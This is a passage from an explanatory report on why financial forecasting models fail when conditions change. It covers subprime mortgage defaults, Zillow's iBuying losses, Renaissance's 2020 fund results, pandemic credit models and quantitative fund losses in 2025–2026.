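Rajan and colleagues had made a similar correction, adding the actual change in each state's house prices over the two years after a loan to the model they refitted each year. The average error fell from 8.3 to 4.9 percentage points for 2005 loans and from 15.1 to 6.1 points for 2006 loans. The correction made little difference for 2001–2004 loans. House prices therefore account for roughly 40% to 60% of the error in the two worst years. Lost soft information may not explain all of the rest, because a model fitted almost entirely to rising prices may misjudge the effect of a fall.

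Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues (2009), in *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis*, put house prices at the centre. With *f* for foreclosures, *p* for house prices and *t* for time, they write

*df*/*dt* = (*df*/*dp*) × (*dp*/*dt*)

A forecaster could have misjudged *df*/*dp*, the effect of house prices on foreclosures, or *dp*/*dt*, the change in house prices over time. "Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis" examines which it was, using only the data available to an analyst at the start of 2005.

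Their best data came from Massachusetts, where property records followed homeowners from the late 1980s. They fitted a model to 2000–2004, when almost no owner owed more than the home was worth, and then gave it the actual house prices from later years. The model accounted for about 85% of the foreclosures by the end of 2007 among subprime borrowers who bought in 2004, and 63% among those who bought in 2005. A second model, fitted to 1990–2004, which included a slump in house prices, accounted for just over half and one third, respectively. It had better data on falling prices but estimated a smaller gap in risk between subprime buyers and others.

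The 2000–2004 model was extrapolating well beyond its training data, so the result depended on the form of its equation, as in the earlier worked example. In the formula Gerardi and colleagues used, the risk of foreclosure rises more and more steeply as an owner's equity shrinks, and the curve happened to continue in roughly the right direction when equity fell below zero. They note that a linear model could not have done this.

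They also read what five large banks had written at the time. One bank's report of August 2005 gave probabilities for the next few years:

| Scenario | Yearly change in house prices | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | +11% | 15% |
| Modestly aggressive | +8% | 15% |
| Base | slowing to +5% | 50% |
| Pessimistic | 0% for three years, then +5% | 15% |
| Meltdown | −5% for three years, then +5% | 5% |

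In the meltdown scenario, the bank predicted losses of 17.1% of the money lent. Prices then fell slightly faster than the scenario assumed, and by 2008 the implied losses on such loans were between 17% and 22%. The bank had closely estimated the effect of falling prices. But it gave the scenario a probability of 5%, so the scenario added less than one percentage point to the expected loss, and the report did not discuss its consequences. Another bank's figures from April 2006 implied that a 20% fall in prices would leave 35% of loans delinquent, and the actual share was 39%.

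The low probability had some basis. A third bank pointed out that national house prices had not fallen in any year since at least 1972. But 33 years without a fall are statistically compatible with a yearly risk of up to about 9%, and that calculation assumes each year is independent, whereas house prices move in long swings. One of the other banks also noted that inflation-adjusted prices had fallen many times.

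Standard & Poor's, which rated mortgage securities, made the opposite mistake, considering a severe slump but badly underestimating its effect. In September 2005 it tested a slump with prices down 30% for half the loans and 10% for the others, and predicted lifetime losses of only 5.8%. One bank replied that its own estimate for the same slump was more than twice as high. In November 2007, Rajan and colleagues report, the agency raised its model's predicted defaults on loans without documents by about 60%.

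The two studies are more compatible than their titles suggest. Falling house prices were probably the larger cause of the losses on 2006 loans. But national prices stayed above their level of two years earlier until August 2007, so falling prices cannot explain why Rajan and colleagues' model missed more than half the defaults on 2004 loans. Gerardi and colleagues concede that their own models often predicted too few defaults. They could not tell whether lending standards had slipped in ways the data did not record or whether their formula understated the effect of prices.

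### Zillow Offers

Zillow is best known for a website that lists homes and estimates their value. Its Zillow Offers service also bought homes directly from their owners, renovated them and resold them, a business known as iBuying. Zillow charged owners for a quick and certain sale, and did not plan to speculate on rising prices. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said on an earnings call (Zillow Group, 2021) that the company had meant to be a "market maker", not a "market risk taker", and had tested the idea on historical data.

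In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). On 2 November, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close its home-buying service and cut about a quarter of its staff. It wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. Including the write-down, the division that ran the service lost $422 million before tax in the quarter.

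Barton's stated reason was that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated". ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* also quotes the company's reasoning that the service could be consistently profitable only at a large scale, which would have taken too much capital and made earnings too volatile.

Zillow got into difficulty while home prices were still rising. On 19 October, two weeks before the closure, Zillow (2021) forecast that US home values would rise by 13.6% over the following year, more than it had predicted a month earlier. But price growth had slowed from an extraordinary pace, which hurt the company because it had priced its offers for faster growth.

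### From a forecast error to a loss on inventory

The business depended on accurately forecasting each home's price three to six months ahead, as Barton explained in remarks quoted by Fortune (2021). Suppose Zillow expects to resell a home for $400,000 in five months and to spend $30,000 on repairs, financing and selling. It can pay $370,000 and break even. If the home sells for $380,000, 5% less than forecast, Zillow loses $20,000. On the earnings call, Zillow Group (2021) said it aimed to stay within two percentage points of break-even, which leaves little room for such errors.

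Errors about single homes tend to cancel out over thousands of purchases, but an error about the whole market affects every home at once. Zillow sold homes that quarter for about $387,000 on average, so an error of one percentage point across 9,680 homes costs about $37 million.

Delays made this worse, because a home that waits for builders needs a forecast for a later date. Zillow blamed its low sales for the quarter on a shortage of capacity to renovate and resell homes. It also could not easily withdraw offers that sellers had already accepted. Zillow held about 9,800 homes at the time of the announcement and had contracts to buy another 8,200, according to RISMedia (2021). It expected to lose a further $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it had not yet bought.

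Even errors about single homes do not cancel out entirely, because owners choose which offers to accept. An owner knows about the damp basement and the noisy neighbours, and can ask an estate agent for a second opinion. Owners accept offers that are too high and sell elsewhere when offers are too low. The company therefore disproportionately buys homes its model has overvalued, even if the model is right on average across all homes. Economists call this adverse selection.

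To estimate the size of the effect, suppose the errors in the offers follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5%, and every owner knows the home's true value and accepts any offer above it. If the offers are right on average, half the owners accept, and the buyer overpays them by an average of 5% × √(2/π), or about 4%. The table shows the results when all offers also share an error.

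| Shared error in offers | Owners who accept | Average overpayment on homes bought |
|---|---|---|
| 5% too low | 16% | 2.6% |
| None | 50% | 4.0% |
| 5% too high | 84% | 6.4% |

When offers are 5% too high, the buyer overpays by more on each home and also buys many more homes, so the total overpayment is 2.7 times as large as with no shared error. A surge in accepted offers is therefore a warning, although a growing company can mistake it for success. Real owners are less well informed than in this calculation, and many will accept a lower price for a fast sale, which makes iBuying possible. The fee has to cover losses from adverse selection as well as repairs.

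The same mechanism limits what a test on historical data can reveal, because the test measures a model's errors on all the homes that sold without showing which owners would have accepted the model's offer.

### Opendoor in the same months

Opendoor, the largest iBuyer, faced the same slowdown and bought even more homes. According to its shareholder letter (Opendoor, 2021), it acquired 15,181 homes in the third quarter and sold 5,988. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of the homes, fell from 13.4% to 8.9%, and it made a net loss of $57 million. After the direct costs of selling and holding the homes, it still kept 7.5% of revenue, down from 10.8% the quarter before.

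Opendoor's finance chief, Carrie Wheeler, attributed the company's margins to seven years of work on data and pricing models, and warned that such margins would not last in a normal market (RISMedia, 2021). According to HousingWire, the company also said it used conservative estimates of price growth, so the margins reflected caution about risk as much as accurate prediction.

The comparison with Opendoor is imperfect because its margins cover only homes it had sold, many of them bought earlier in the boom, and it ended the quarter with 17,164 unsold homes worth $6.3 billion. The slowdown also hurt the whole industry. Zillow's *Q3 2021 iBuyer Report* (2021) found that the typical markup between an iBuyer's purchase and its sale fell from 6.7% to 1.8% in one quarter, and that in several cities the typical home sold at a loss. Those figures include Zillow's own sales, which may account for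 some of the fall. The slowdown explains why margins shrank across the industry, but not why Zillow had to leave the business while its larger rival kept expanding.

### The algorithm or its managers

Zillow said that prices were too unpredictable, but it had reason to blame the market rather than its model or management, because its main product is a website that publishes price estimates. It had first blamed a labour shortage for its difficulties (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2021), and the overpayment became clear only later.

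TradingView's *Zillow Time to print some spreads on calls*, a post on a website for traders, gives a different account in what reads like a news report, though it names no source. It states that Zillow adjusted its algorithms to make higher offers when prices were rising at record speed, and then won so many homes that it had to stop bidding. If this is right, the overpayment began with Zillow's decision to compete harder, which it used the model to apply to thousands of homes.

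The post is weak evidence by itself, but other facts are consistent with it. Zillow's purchases reached a record in the quarter when its offers were most excessive, which is what would have happened if someone had raised all the offers together. An honest error in the price forecast would have produced the same pattern, though, and Zillow has not released the records that could show which explanation is right. In either case, Zillow's managers decided how fast to buy, even though they lacked the builders to renovate the homes the company already owned. They also believed that the service had to be large to become profitable, which made missing a purchase look worse than offering slightly too much.

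## The 2020 pandemic: Renaissance's funds and banks' models

Zillow's losses came late in a housing boom that followed a far more abrupt change, the arrival of Covid-19 in early 2020. Governments closed much of the economy within weeks, and stock prices collapsed. Renaissance Technologies, the world's largest quantitative hedge fund firm, lost billions of dollars of its clients' money that year, while its fund for insiders had one of its best years ever. Lenders' models predicted a wave of defaults that never came, whereas in 2007 they had predicted too few.

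### What was new in the data

Stocks entered a bear market faster than ever before and then staged a rebound unlike any in nine decades, according to Bloomberg's *Renaissance, Two Sigma See Losses as Quant Giants Navigate Chaos* (2020). From the end of February to mid-November, the VIX averaged 33, 14 points above its average for the previous 30 years. In March, exchanges halted all US stock trading four times, the first such halts in more than 20 years.

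US unemployment reached almost 15% in April, the highest since monthly records began in 1948. *COVID-19, Credit Risk and Macro Fundamentals* (Dubinova, Lucas and Telg, 2021) reports that industrial production fell 12.7% that month. Over twelve months it fell 16.3%, comparable to the worst of the 2008 crisis, so the speed of the fall was more unusual than its depth. Models that used yearly growth rates received inputs near the edge of their training data, while those that used monthly changes received inputs far outside it.

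The policy response was also new. *Government and Private Household Debt Relief during COVID-19* (Cherry, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) lists $267 billion in stimulus checks, $659 billion in loans to businesses and about $585 billion in unemployment benefits. Total household income rose while millions of people lost their jobs. Most unemployed workers received more in benefits than they had earned, whereas benefits in a typical recession replace about 40% of lost pay, according to *Why is the Default Rate So Low?* (Dettling and Lambie-Hanson, 2021).

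### Renaissance's four funds

Jim Simons, a mathematician and former codebreaker, founded Renaissance in 1982. Its reputation rests on the Medallion fund, which has returned about 40% a year on average and has had no outside investors since 2005. Outsiders can invest in three other funds, RIEF, RIDA and RIDGE. Bloomberg's *Renaissance Clients Pull Out After Firm’s Rotten Run of Results* gives their 2020 results from letters to investors. The figure for Medallion's 2020 return comes from an unnamed investor in the fund, quoted in Institutional Investor's *Renaissance’s Medallion Fund Surged 76% in 2020*.

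| Fund | Strategy | Return in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| RIEF | Mostly bets on rising US-listed stocks, partly hedged | −19% |
| RIDA | Global stocks and futures, meant to have little link to the stock market | −32% |
| RIDGE | Global stocks, market-neutral | −31% |
| Medallion | Short-term trading in many markets | +76% |
| S&P 500, with dividends | | about +18% |

*The index return combines the two part-year figures that Bloomberg reports.*

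A fund's beta is the percentage it typically moves when the index moves by 1%. Renaissance Technologies' *Form ADV* (2020), a disclosure document for US regulators, gives RIEF a target beta of 0.4 or less, so it should lose no more than 8% when the index falls 20%. The index fell 20% in the first quarter, and RIEF lost about 14%, according to Bloomberg's *Renaissance Says Quant Models Misfired During March Mayhem*. If market exposure caused the whole loss, the fund's true beta was about 0.7. Renaissance concedes in the disclosure, dated 30 March, that the beta models "in recent volatile markets have not performed as expected".

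The public knows Renaissance's letters to investors through Bloomberg's reporting. According to Bloomberg, the firm explained in April that its systems had followed the beta models' estimates, adding market exposure in early January and reducing it later in the quarter. In September it told clients that its funds "depend on models that are trained on historical data", and that abnormal results, good or bad, were unsurprising in such a year. It blamed the losses on too little hedging in March and then, because the models had "overcompensated", too much from April to June. Most of this account of the hedging is Bloomberg's paraphrase. The regulatory disclosure confirms that the beta models failed in March, but it came too early to confirm the excess hedging that followed.

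### Hedging too late and then too much

Renaissance does not publish its models, but a much simpler rule produces the same sequence. Suppose a fund wants its value to move by about 2% in a typical month. It estimates the stock market's monthly volatility, σ, puts the fraction 2%/σ of its capital into stocks and keeps the rest in cash. After each month it updates the estimate, giving equal weight to the old figure and the latest market return, *r*:

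new σ² = ½ × (old σ²) + ½ × *r*²

After a long calm period, σ is 4%, so the fund has half its money in stocks. The index then falls from 100 to 80 in a month and takes two months to recover.

| Month | Index | Estimated volatility | Share in stocks | Fund's value at end | Value if share stays at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 to 80 | 4.0% | 50% | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| 2 | 80 to 90 | 14.4% | 14% | 91.6 | 95.6 |
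| 3 | 90 to 100 | 13.5% | 15% | 93.1 | 100.9 |

The index ends where it began, but the fund has lost 7%. The fund held the most stock just before the crash, because the market had recently been calm, and very little during the recovery. The risk estimate also stays high in the third month because the formula squares the return, so a sharp rise counts as risk just as a sharp fall does.

The rule would have helped in a longer decline. If the index had fallen another 20% in the second month, the fund would have lost less than 3%, while a fund that stayed half invested would have lost 10%. The rule correctly predicts that one volatile month will follow another, but it loses money in this example because the index rises in the second month.

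Errors in estimating beta can make a market-neutral fund lose money both when the market falls and when it rises. Suppose a fund's holdings normally have a beta of zero, but their beta rises to 0.3 during a crash. A 20% fall in the index then costs the fund 6%. Its model averages the old and new betas to get 0.15, and the fund shorts enough of the index to cancel that. If the holdings then return to normal, the fund is left with a beta of −0.15. The S&P 500 rose 47% from April to December, and a rally of that size would cost the fund another 7%.

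### What the hedging does not explain

RIDA's losses partly fit this account, because the fund lost heavily while the market was rising. It was down 9% for the year on 17 April, according to Institutional Investor's *The Famed Medallion Fund Is Crushing It*, and about 20% by the end of July, according to Bloomberg's *Renaissance Hedge Funds See Red in 2020 While Market Turns Green* (2020). But the explanation in the September letter covers only the months to June, and the fund fell further after July, to a loss of 32% by December.

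RIEF's figures raise a similar doubt. The fund was down 14% by the end of March and 19% by the end of the year. If it had hedged away all its market exposure for those nine months, it would have stayed at about −14%. Over-hedging could have deepened the loss only if the fund's true beta fell below zero. If it didn't, the fund's stock picks must have done badly too, which is a failure of the return forecasts, not the hedge.

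In December the firm gave clients a different explanation. It conceded that results were worse in 2020 than its record would have suggested, but argued that such a bad stretch was "not shocking" in so long a history. Both statements can be true, because a result with a 5% chance in any one year has a 54% chance of occurring at least once in 15 years, roughly RIEF's age. RIEF had also done worse before, losing 36% between May 2007 and April 2009. But the odds come from Renaissance's own model, which was itself shaped by history. And if 2020 was ordinary bad luck, it is hard to see why the firm made repairing the funds its highest priority. Bloomberg's *Simons Makes Billions While Renaissance Investors Fume at Losses* reported complaints from clients who heard a call with executives that nobody had properly explained what went wrong. Investors withdrew at least $5 billion within about two months.

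Other quantitative funds had very different results in the same market. Bloomberg reports that the 480 funds the research firm Aurum tracks lost about 1% on average through October. D.E. Shaw's main fund gained about 15%, and funds at Two Sigma ranged from a gain of 5% to a loss of 23%. Unfamiliar conditions alone therefore do not explain Renaissance's year. Crowding may have contributed. Andrew Lo, who co-wrote the studies of August 2007, told Bloomberg that a preliminary analysis showed more dislocation in March 2020 than in that episode. How much this dislocation affected Renaissance's portfolios is unknown.

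### Why Medallion did well

Medallion holds positions for between a few seconds and a few months, while RIEF holds stocks for up to a year. The investor who spoke to Institutional Investor attributed Medallion's results to its shorter holding time, which let it adapt as the market turned, and its greater leverage, which enlarged its gains in the rebound. He added that the fund's profits and losses had swung hugely in March. Renaissance declined to comment, so any fuller explanation is inference.

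One likely reason is that a short-term forecast is tested quickly. If a model predicts the next day's price and the market has changed, the fund can see the error the next day and drop the position. A stock that RIEF bought in January on a six-month forecast could stay in the portfolio through the crash and the rebound. Short-term trading also produces many more results from the new conditions, so analysts can refit the model sooner.

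Panic may also have made Medallion's trades more profitable if, like Khandani and Lo's simulated strategy, the fund bought from sellers in a hurry. Medallion's record is consistent with this, since its only better years than 2020 appear to have been 2000 and 2008, when stock markets also fell sharply.

Trading quickly doesn't always protect a fund, though. In August 2007 the crowd's selling hurt even the version of the simulated strategy that traded every five minutes. Renaissance also couldn't have run its clients' money the way it runs Medallion. It keeps Medallion at about $10 billion because larger trades would move prices against it, and RIEF alone had more than $30 billion.

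### The Bank of England's survey

In August 2020 the Bank of England asked banks how the pandemic had affected their use of machine learning. The sample was 17 UK banks and nine foreign banks with UK operations, which together held about 88% of UK bank assets, according to the Bank's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021). Six insurers also replied, but the Bank left them out because they were too few to represent their industry.

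About 35% of the banks, or roughly nine of the 26, reported that their models had got worse. Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew (2020), in *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*, attribute this to large movements in the economy, such as rising unemployment, and to mortgage forbearance, in which lenders let borrowers pause or reduce payments. Banks also had to recalibrate traditional models. Bholat and colleagues think the pandemic caused both "data drift" and "concept drift", which correspond roughly to covariate shift and concept shift.

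The survey did not test these explanations, which are the Bank's own. It recorded whether banks thought the effect was large or small, but did not measure errors or losses. The other 65% did not necessarily have robust models, because loans made before the pandemic had had only a few months to go bad. Half the banks considered machine learning more important to their future than before, and none considered it less important.

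### Defaults that never came

Cherry and colleagues fitted a regression to individual US mortgages from 2006 to 2017 to predict whether a borrower would be at least 30 days behind on payments. Its inputs were state unemployment, local house prices, and the borrower's credit score, debts and home equity. The training data included the financial crisis, and the model reproduced that period's delinquency rates well. For April 2020 it predicted that 6.85% of mortgages would be delinquent, but the actual rate fell from 3% to 1.8% during the pandemic. When the gap between the predicted and actual rates was widest, it amounted to about 2.5 million predicted defaults that did not happen.

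Unemployment of 15% was outside the range of the model's training data, so extrapolation could explain part of the error, but not all of it. By the end of 2020 unemployment was below 7%, a level common in the training data, and the model still predicted a delinquency rate above 3% when the actual rate was below 2%. The relation between unemployment and delinquency had changed, so this was mainly a concept shift.

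The change was partly in which loans counted as delinquent. More than 70 million Americans entered forbearance between March 2020 and May 2021, on loans worth $2.3 trillion. The CARES Act, the relief law of March 2020, barred lenders from reporting a loan in forbearance as delinquent if the borrower had been up to date when the forbearance began. Dettling and Lambie-Hanson therefore counted borrowers who were either delinquent or in forbearance. The combined share rose and fell with unemployment, much as delinquency alone had in the previous recession. People who lost their jobs still missed payments, but their credit records no longer showed it. Many of them recovered, and about three quarters of the mortgage borrowers had left forbearance by May 2021.

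Besides relief, a drop in new loans to risky borrowers held down delinquencies in the car loan market, according to *Delinquency Rates and the “Missing Originations” in the Auto Loan Market* (Bord and Nathe, 2022).

In *COVID-19 Broke My Credit Loss Model* (2020), Cristian deRitis, an economist at Moody's Analytics, attributes the failure to a missing variable. He argues that borrowers stop paying when they lose income, and that unemployment had predicted default only because it usually came with lost income. On this view, whether a concept shift occurred depends on the inputs the analyst chose, because the link between income and default may have barely changed even though the link between unemployment and default broke.

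Accounting for government support in a default model is difficult. Dubinova and colleagues studied companies with credit ratings and found that models based on industrial production predicted too many defaults in 2020. When they added the growth of government subsidies and fitted the new model to pre-pandemic data, it predicted too few, because subsidies had never been so large. However, in the published version of the study, *Covid-19, credit risk management modeling, and government support*, Telg, Dubinova and Lucas (2023) conclude that economic growth remained a stable and sufficient predictor of credit risk. The evidence that the link between the economy and defaults broke is therefore weaker for companies than for households.

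Credit models could also overreact, like the volatility rule. *A Spatio-Temporal Machine Learning Model for Mortgage Credit Risk* (2024) tests several models on mortgage data in which defaults jumped in 2020, perhaps because the data count paused payments as missed. When trained on data that included 2020, all the models predicted very high worst-case losses for 2021, but defaults returned to normal that year. Models whose regional risk component was fixed over time predicted lower worst-case losses than the others.

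### Overriding the models

Banks could not wait for better models, because accounting rules require them to set money aside for expected loan losses. deRitis describes three stopgaps that lenders were using or considering. A bank could run its model and adjust the result by hand, though for an unprecedented event the adjustment is an educated guess. It could feed the model an "effective" unemployment rate, lowered to reflect benefits, but auditors would probably object more to altered inputs than to an open adjustment of the result. Or it could ignore the model for the worst quarter and interpolate between the quarters on either side.

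European banks made large manual adjustments, called overlays, to their models' results. Their charges for expected losses in 2020 averaged 3.5 times those of 2019, and overlays made up 27% of the charge on average, according to *Covid-19*, by the accounting firm Mazars. In a letter to banks, the European Central Bank (2020) had recommended that overlays point in the same direction as the economic scenarios and rest on verifiable evidence.

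Most of the expected losses did not arrive. Mazars' *Financial reporting of European banks* (2022) finds that the average charge fell by 81% in 2021. Mazars' *Financial reporting of European banks in the context of Covid-19* (2021) reports that most of the banks with the largest increases in 2020 were booking net gains by the first half of 2021. Yet all 18 banks that disclosed their overlays still held some that added to losses. Judgement had therefore mostly made provisions more cautious, when models driven by the economy already tended to be too pessimistic.

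That caution was easier to defend at the time, because government support might only have postponed the defaults. In November 2021 the ECB still thought the support could be hiding the real damage. The published totals also do not show whether the banks would have done better by trusting their models, because they combine the models' output with the overlays. After the pandemic, the ECB (2024) found that most banks still had too little data to model new kinds of risk, such as geopolitical and environmental shocks, and judged overlays the best solution available.

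## Quantitative funds in 2025 and 2026

Renaissance lost money for its clients in 2020 during a historically fast crash and rebound. In the summer of 2025, other quantitative funds lost money steadily in a calm market that was setting records. Quantitative funds lost much more in July and October 2026, when investors rushed to sell stocks tied to artificial intelligence (AI). The 2026 losses were largest in China, where most quantitative money is in funds that hold shares and try to beat a published index. Anyone can subtract the index's return from such a fund's return to see how much of a loss came from the market and how much from the fund's own choices.

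### A slow loss in a rising market

From June to late July 2025, quantitative funds that buy some US stocks and short others lost a little money day after day. Goldman Sachs's prime brokerage unit, which finances hedge funds and can see their trades, estimated the total loss at 4.2%. US stocks rose about 8% over the same weeks, and funds run by human stock pickers had no comparable losses.

MSCI's *Unraveling Summer 2025’s Quant Fund Wobble* (2025) traces the losses to what traders call a junk rally. MSCI, which sells indices and risk models, measured factor returns between 1 June and 25 July. Heavily shorted stocks, volatile stocks and those most sensitive to the market did well, while profitable companies and recent winners lagged. The factor for market sensitivity earned about 2.5% a month, while the profitability and momentum factors each lost about 1%. These moves hurt funds that own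 profitable companies and recent winners and short weaker ones.

The moves were nearly double the size that MSCI's risk model had forecast as typical, or larger. If returns follow a bell curve, a single factor moves by two standard deviations or more in about one period in 20, and MSCI chose which factors to study after seeing them move. The moves could therefore have been bad luck, although that is less likely because several factors moved against the funds together.

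MSCI also found an effect that its risk model could not represent, because a linear model only adds up the separate effects of a stock's traits. If heavy short-selling adds 3% to a stock's return and high volatility adds 2%, the model predicts that a stock with both traits will gain 5%. In the summer of 2025, stocks with both traits gained more than the sum, so a fund that had shorted them lost on each factor and again on the combination. Nearly half of the most heavily shorted fifth of US stocks were also highly volatile. But MSCI shows this effect only for June and July, so it is unclear whether the relation had changed or the model had always missed it.

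Crowding probably also contributed. Stocks that many funds hold because of a shared trait tend to move together. This correlation fell during the episode for momentum, profitability and two other factors, which MSCI interprets as a sign that funds were closing crowded positions. Several factors reversed in late July, as the funds reportedly recovered some of their losses. The reversal suggests temporary selling pressure, as in August 2007. However, MSCI had no records of the funds' holdings, and it sells the crowding measure it recommends.

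### The AI trade reverses

By June 2026, momentum investing had become largely a bet on AI, because shares in chipmakers such as Micron and Intel had risen by around 200% that year. An S&P momentum index had climbed for almost three years to its highest level since at least 2002, as Lee reported for Bloomberg. Then chip stocks fell, while shares in cheaper, less exciting companies rose.

According to Goldman figures in Mackenzie and Cooper's *AI selloff drives quant funds' worst performance since August* (2026), quantitative funds' gain for the year shrank from 14.4% on 22 June to 10.8% about two weeks later. Stock pickers had crowded into the same technology shares and lost 2.2%. They then left AI trades so quickly that hedge fund leverage fell to its lowest level in a year. So human sellers helped move the prices that the models traded on.

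The 2025 episode would have been a poor guide to the 2026 one. Momentum lost money in both, but volatile, unprofitable stocks led in 2025, while the least volatile stocks rebounded in 2026.

Chinese stocks had their sharpest fall of the year so far in the week of 13 to 17 July. Several leading quantitative managers lost about 15% that week, far more than mutual funds did, according to Caixin's *头部量化私募上周普跌15%* (2026). Every fund in the sample that was tied to the CSI 1000, an index of smaller companies, lost money. So did 99% of those tied to the CSI 300 (the largest companies) and the CSI 500 (mid-sized companies).

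Over the whole of July, long-only quantitative funds, which do not short stocks, lost 17% on average, according to Hedgeweek's *China macro hedge funds weather July selloff as quants take heavy losses* (2026). The average loss was 15.67% in a different sample, according to Wang Xueqing and Wang Hui's *量化“信仰”* (2026). Only 4% of more than 1,300 quantitative products made money, according to CFi.CN's *DeepSeek创始人量化基金7月暴跌超20%* (2026).

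### Separating the market's loss from the model's

Most of these funds are "index-enhanced". They stay almost fully invested in shares and use a model to hold more of some stocks and less of others than the index does. Their return therefore has two parts:

fund return = index return + excess return

The model is meant to produce only the excess return. If the index falls 20% and the fund falls 18%, the model has produced an excess return of two percentage points, even though the investor has lost a lot of money.

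| July 2026 | CSI 300 | CSI 500 | CSI 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The index | −7.9% | −17% | about −20% |
| Average fund tied to it | – | −18.7% | −20.0% |
| A High-Flyer fund tied to it | −21.6% | −21.8% | – |

*Index and fund returns from Hedgeweek, CFi.CN, Wang and Hao, and China Economic Net.*

The fund averages come from Wang Xueqing and Hao Jian's *市场波动成压力测试* (2026). In July, the average CSI 1000 fund fell almost exactly as far as its index, so its model made little difference. The average CSI 500 fund fell about 1.7 points more than its index, less than a tenth of its total loss. Most investors in these funds lost money mainly because Chinese shares fell, and they would have lost nearly as much in a plain index fund.

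High-Flyer, whose founder Liang Wenfeng also founded the AI company DeepSeek, is an exception. All nine of its listed products lost more than 20% in July, as Li Na reported in *梁文锋旗下幻方量化* (2026). The worst lost 22.15%. China Economic Net's *下半年大幅回撤* (2026) gives monthly figures for a product benchmarked to the CSI 300. It lost 21.63% in July, nearly 14 percentage points more than the index, which lost about 7.9%. The market's fall accounts for a little over a third of the product's loss, and the rest is due to the fund's own choices.

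Riskier shares alone could explain the whole gap between the High-Flyer fund and the falling index only if the fund tended to fall 2.7% for every 1% fall in the index. The fund and High-Flyer's CSI 500 product lost almost the same amount although their indices fell by very different amounts, which suggests that both held many of the same stocks, or at least stocks with the same traits.

Those choices had probably been profitable earlier in the year. The CSI 300 product's later returns imply that it gained about 27% in the first half. After July, it regained 8.22% in August, lost 1.93% in September and lost another 5.81% by 14 October, when it was down 0.66% for the year. An investor who might have been impressed by the model in June would have thought it a failure on July's results alone.

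The reports on High-Flyer give its returns but not the positions or forecasts behind them. Its losses therefore reflect the firm's whole investment process and do not show how much of that process learned models control.

### October and November

Quantitative funds rebounded sharply at first. Long-only funds in the sample that Wang and Wang cite gained an average of 9.09% in the first week of August, but the average fund was still about 8% below its level at the end of June.

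The selling resumed in October. Hedgeweek's *China quant hedge funds suffer double-digit losses in October tech rout* (2026) reports losses of more than 10% for all six long-only strategies it covers, each tied to a different index or style. Funds tied to the CSI 300 lost 11% that month and were down 8.5% for the year, while those tied to the CSI 1000 lost 16.7% and were down 13% for the year.

This time all six also trailed their benchmarks, the worst by 4.4 points. The article does not give the index returns, but that figure limits what they could have been. The CSI 1000 must have fallen by at least 12.3%, or its funds would have trailed it by more than 4.4 points. The CSI 300 must have fallen by at least 6.6%, and probably by more than July's 7.9%, because China's benchmark index had its worst month in over a decade. The market again caused most of the losses, but the models made them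 worse for almost all managers, whereas in July the damage had varied widely between managers.

The shortfall continued into November. From the start of October to 6 November, funds tied to the CSI 300, CSI 500 and CSI 1000 each trailed their index on average, according to Eastmoney's *收益不尽如人意* (2026). Some strategies were still well ahead of their indexes for the year. Funds tied to the CSI 2000, an index of still smaller companies, had beaten it by 18.5 percentage points by the end of October.

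Human managers in China did badly too. Hedgeweek's *Chinese hedge funds suffer double-digit losses in October AI selloff* (2026) reports double-digit losses at some funds where people choose the stocks. Caixin's *全球六成对冲基金10月亏损* (2026) reports that an index of Chinese hedge funds that trade shares fell 11.35% in October, and that its quantitative long-only component fell 13.93%.

Losses outside China were much smaller but unusually widespread. An index of market-neutral funds lost 2.48% in October, its worst October on record, while the S&P 500 lost only 0.87%, according to Institutional Investor's *Even Market-Neutral Funds Couldn’t Escape the AI Slump in October* (2026). Because these funds hedge away the market, their whole return is in effect excess return, so the S&P 500's fall does not explain their losses.

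On 15 October 2026, stock pickers, quantitative funds and firms that combine many strategies each lost more than 0.8%. Goldman found that the three groups never all lost that much on the same day from the pandemic to the end of 2025, but did so three times in 2026. HedgeCo.Net's *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week* (2026) quotes an investor who concluded that much of the industry had been trading the same theme.

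Some large firms avoided losses in the October selloff, so relying on models did not by itself determine a fund's result. D.E. Shaw's main fund gained 0.7% that month and Quantedge gained 7.2%, according to Hedgeweek's *Crowded trades trigger widespread hedge fund losses as October selloff extends* (2026).

The Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 6.4% on 5 November, its largest one-day fall since March 2020. It had fallen 14% from its high by the time US stocks rebounded in late November, according to HedgeCo.Net's *Hedge Funds Return to Buying U.S. Stocks for the First Time* (2026). Despite the rebound, about 60% of hedge funds worldwide lost money in November, and some Chinese quantitative strategies lost 9%, according to Caixin's *全球对冲基金连续三月下跌* (2026).

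High-Flyer's products were generally down more than 20% for the year by the end of November, according to JRJ's *李蓓业绩差？* (2026). The article is an informal market column, but the figure is plausible given the average losses in October and November.

### Momentum crashes

Momentum strategies tend to earn steady gains and then lose a great deal at once. Kent Daniel and Tobias Moskowitz found in *Momentum Crashes* (2016) that these losses tend to come after the market has fallen a long way, when volatility is high and prices suddenly rebound.

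The cause is a change in which stocks the factor holds. In a falling market, the stocks most sensitive to the market fall furthest, so a momentum strategy shorts them and buys steadier ones. Suppose the stocks it buys have a beta of 0.5 and the stocks it shorts have a beta of 1.5. A strategy that holds equal amounts of each looks neutral, but it has a beta of −1, so a 20% rebound in the market costs it about 20%.

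China in July 2026 looks like the opposite case. After a long rally, the stocks most sensitive to the market are the winners. With the two betas swapped, the strategy has a beta of +1 and loses about 10% when the market falls 10%. A long-only fund cannot short the losers, but it takes on some of the same sensitivity when it holds more of the winners than its index does.

This account does not work for the United States. Lee describes steady gains in the S&P 500 during one of the worst weeks for momentum, when a strategy with a positive beta should have made money. Investors leaving crowded AI positions better explain why the winners fell while the rest of the market rose.

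The conditions that Daniel and Moskowitz identified, a deep fall in the market followed by a rebound, would also have been a poor warning in June 2026, when the market was near its high.

### Why some funds lost so much more

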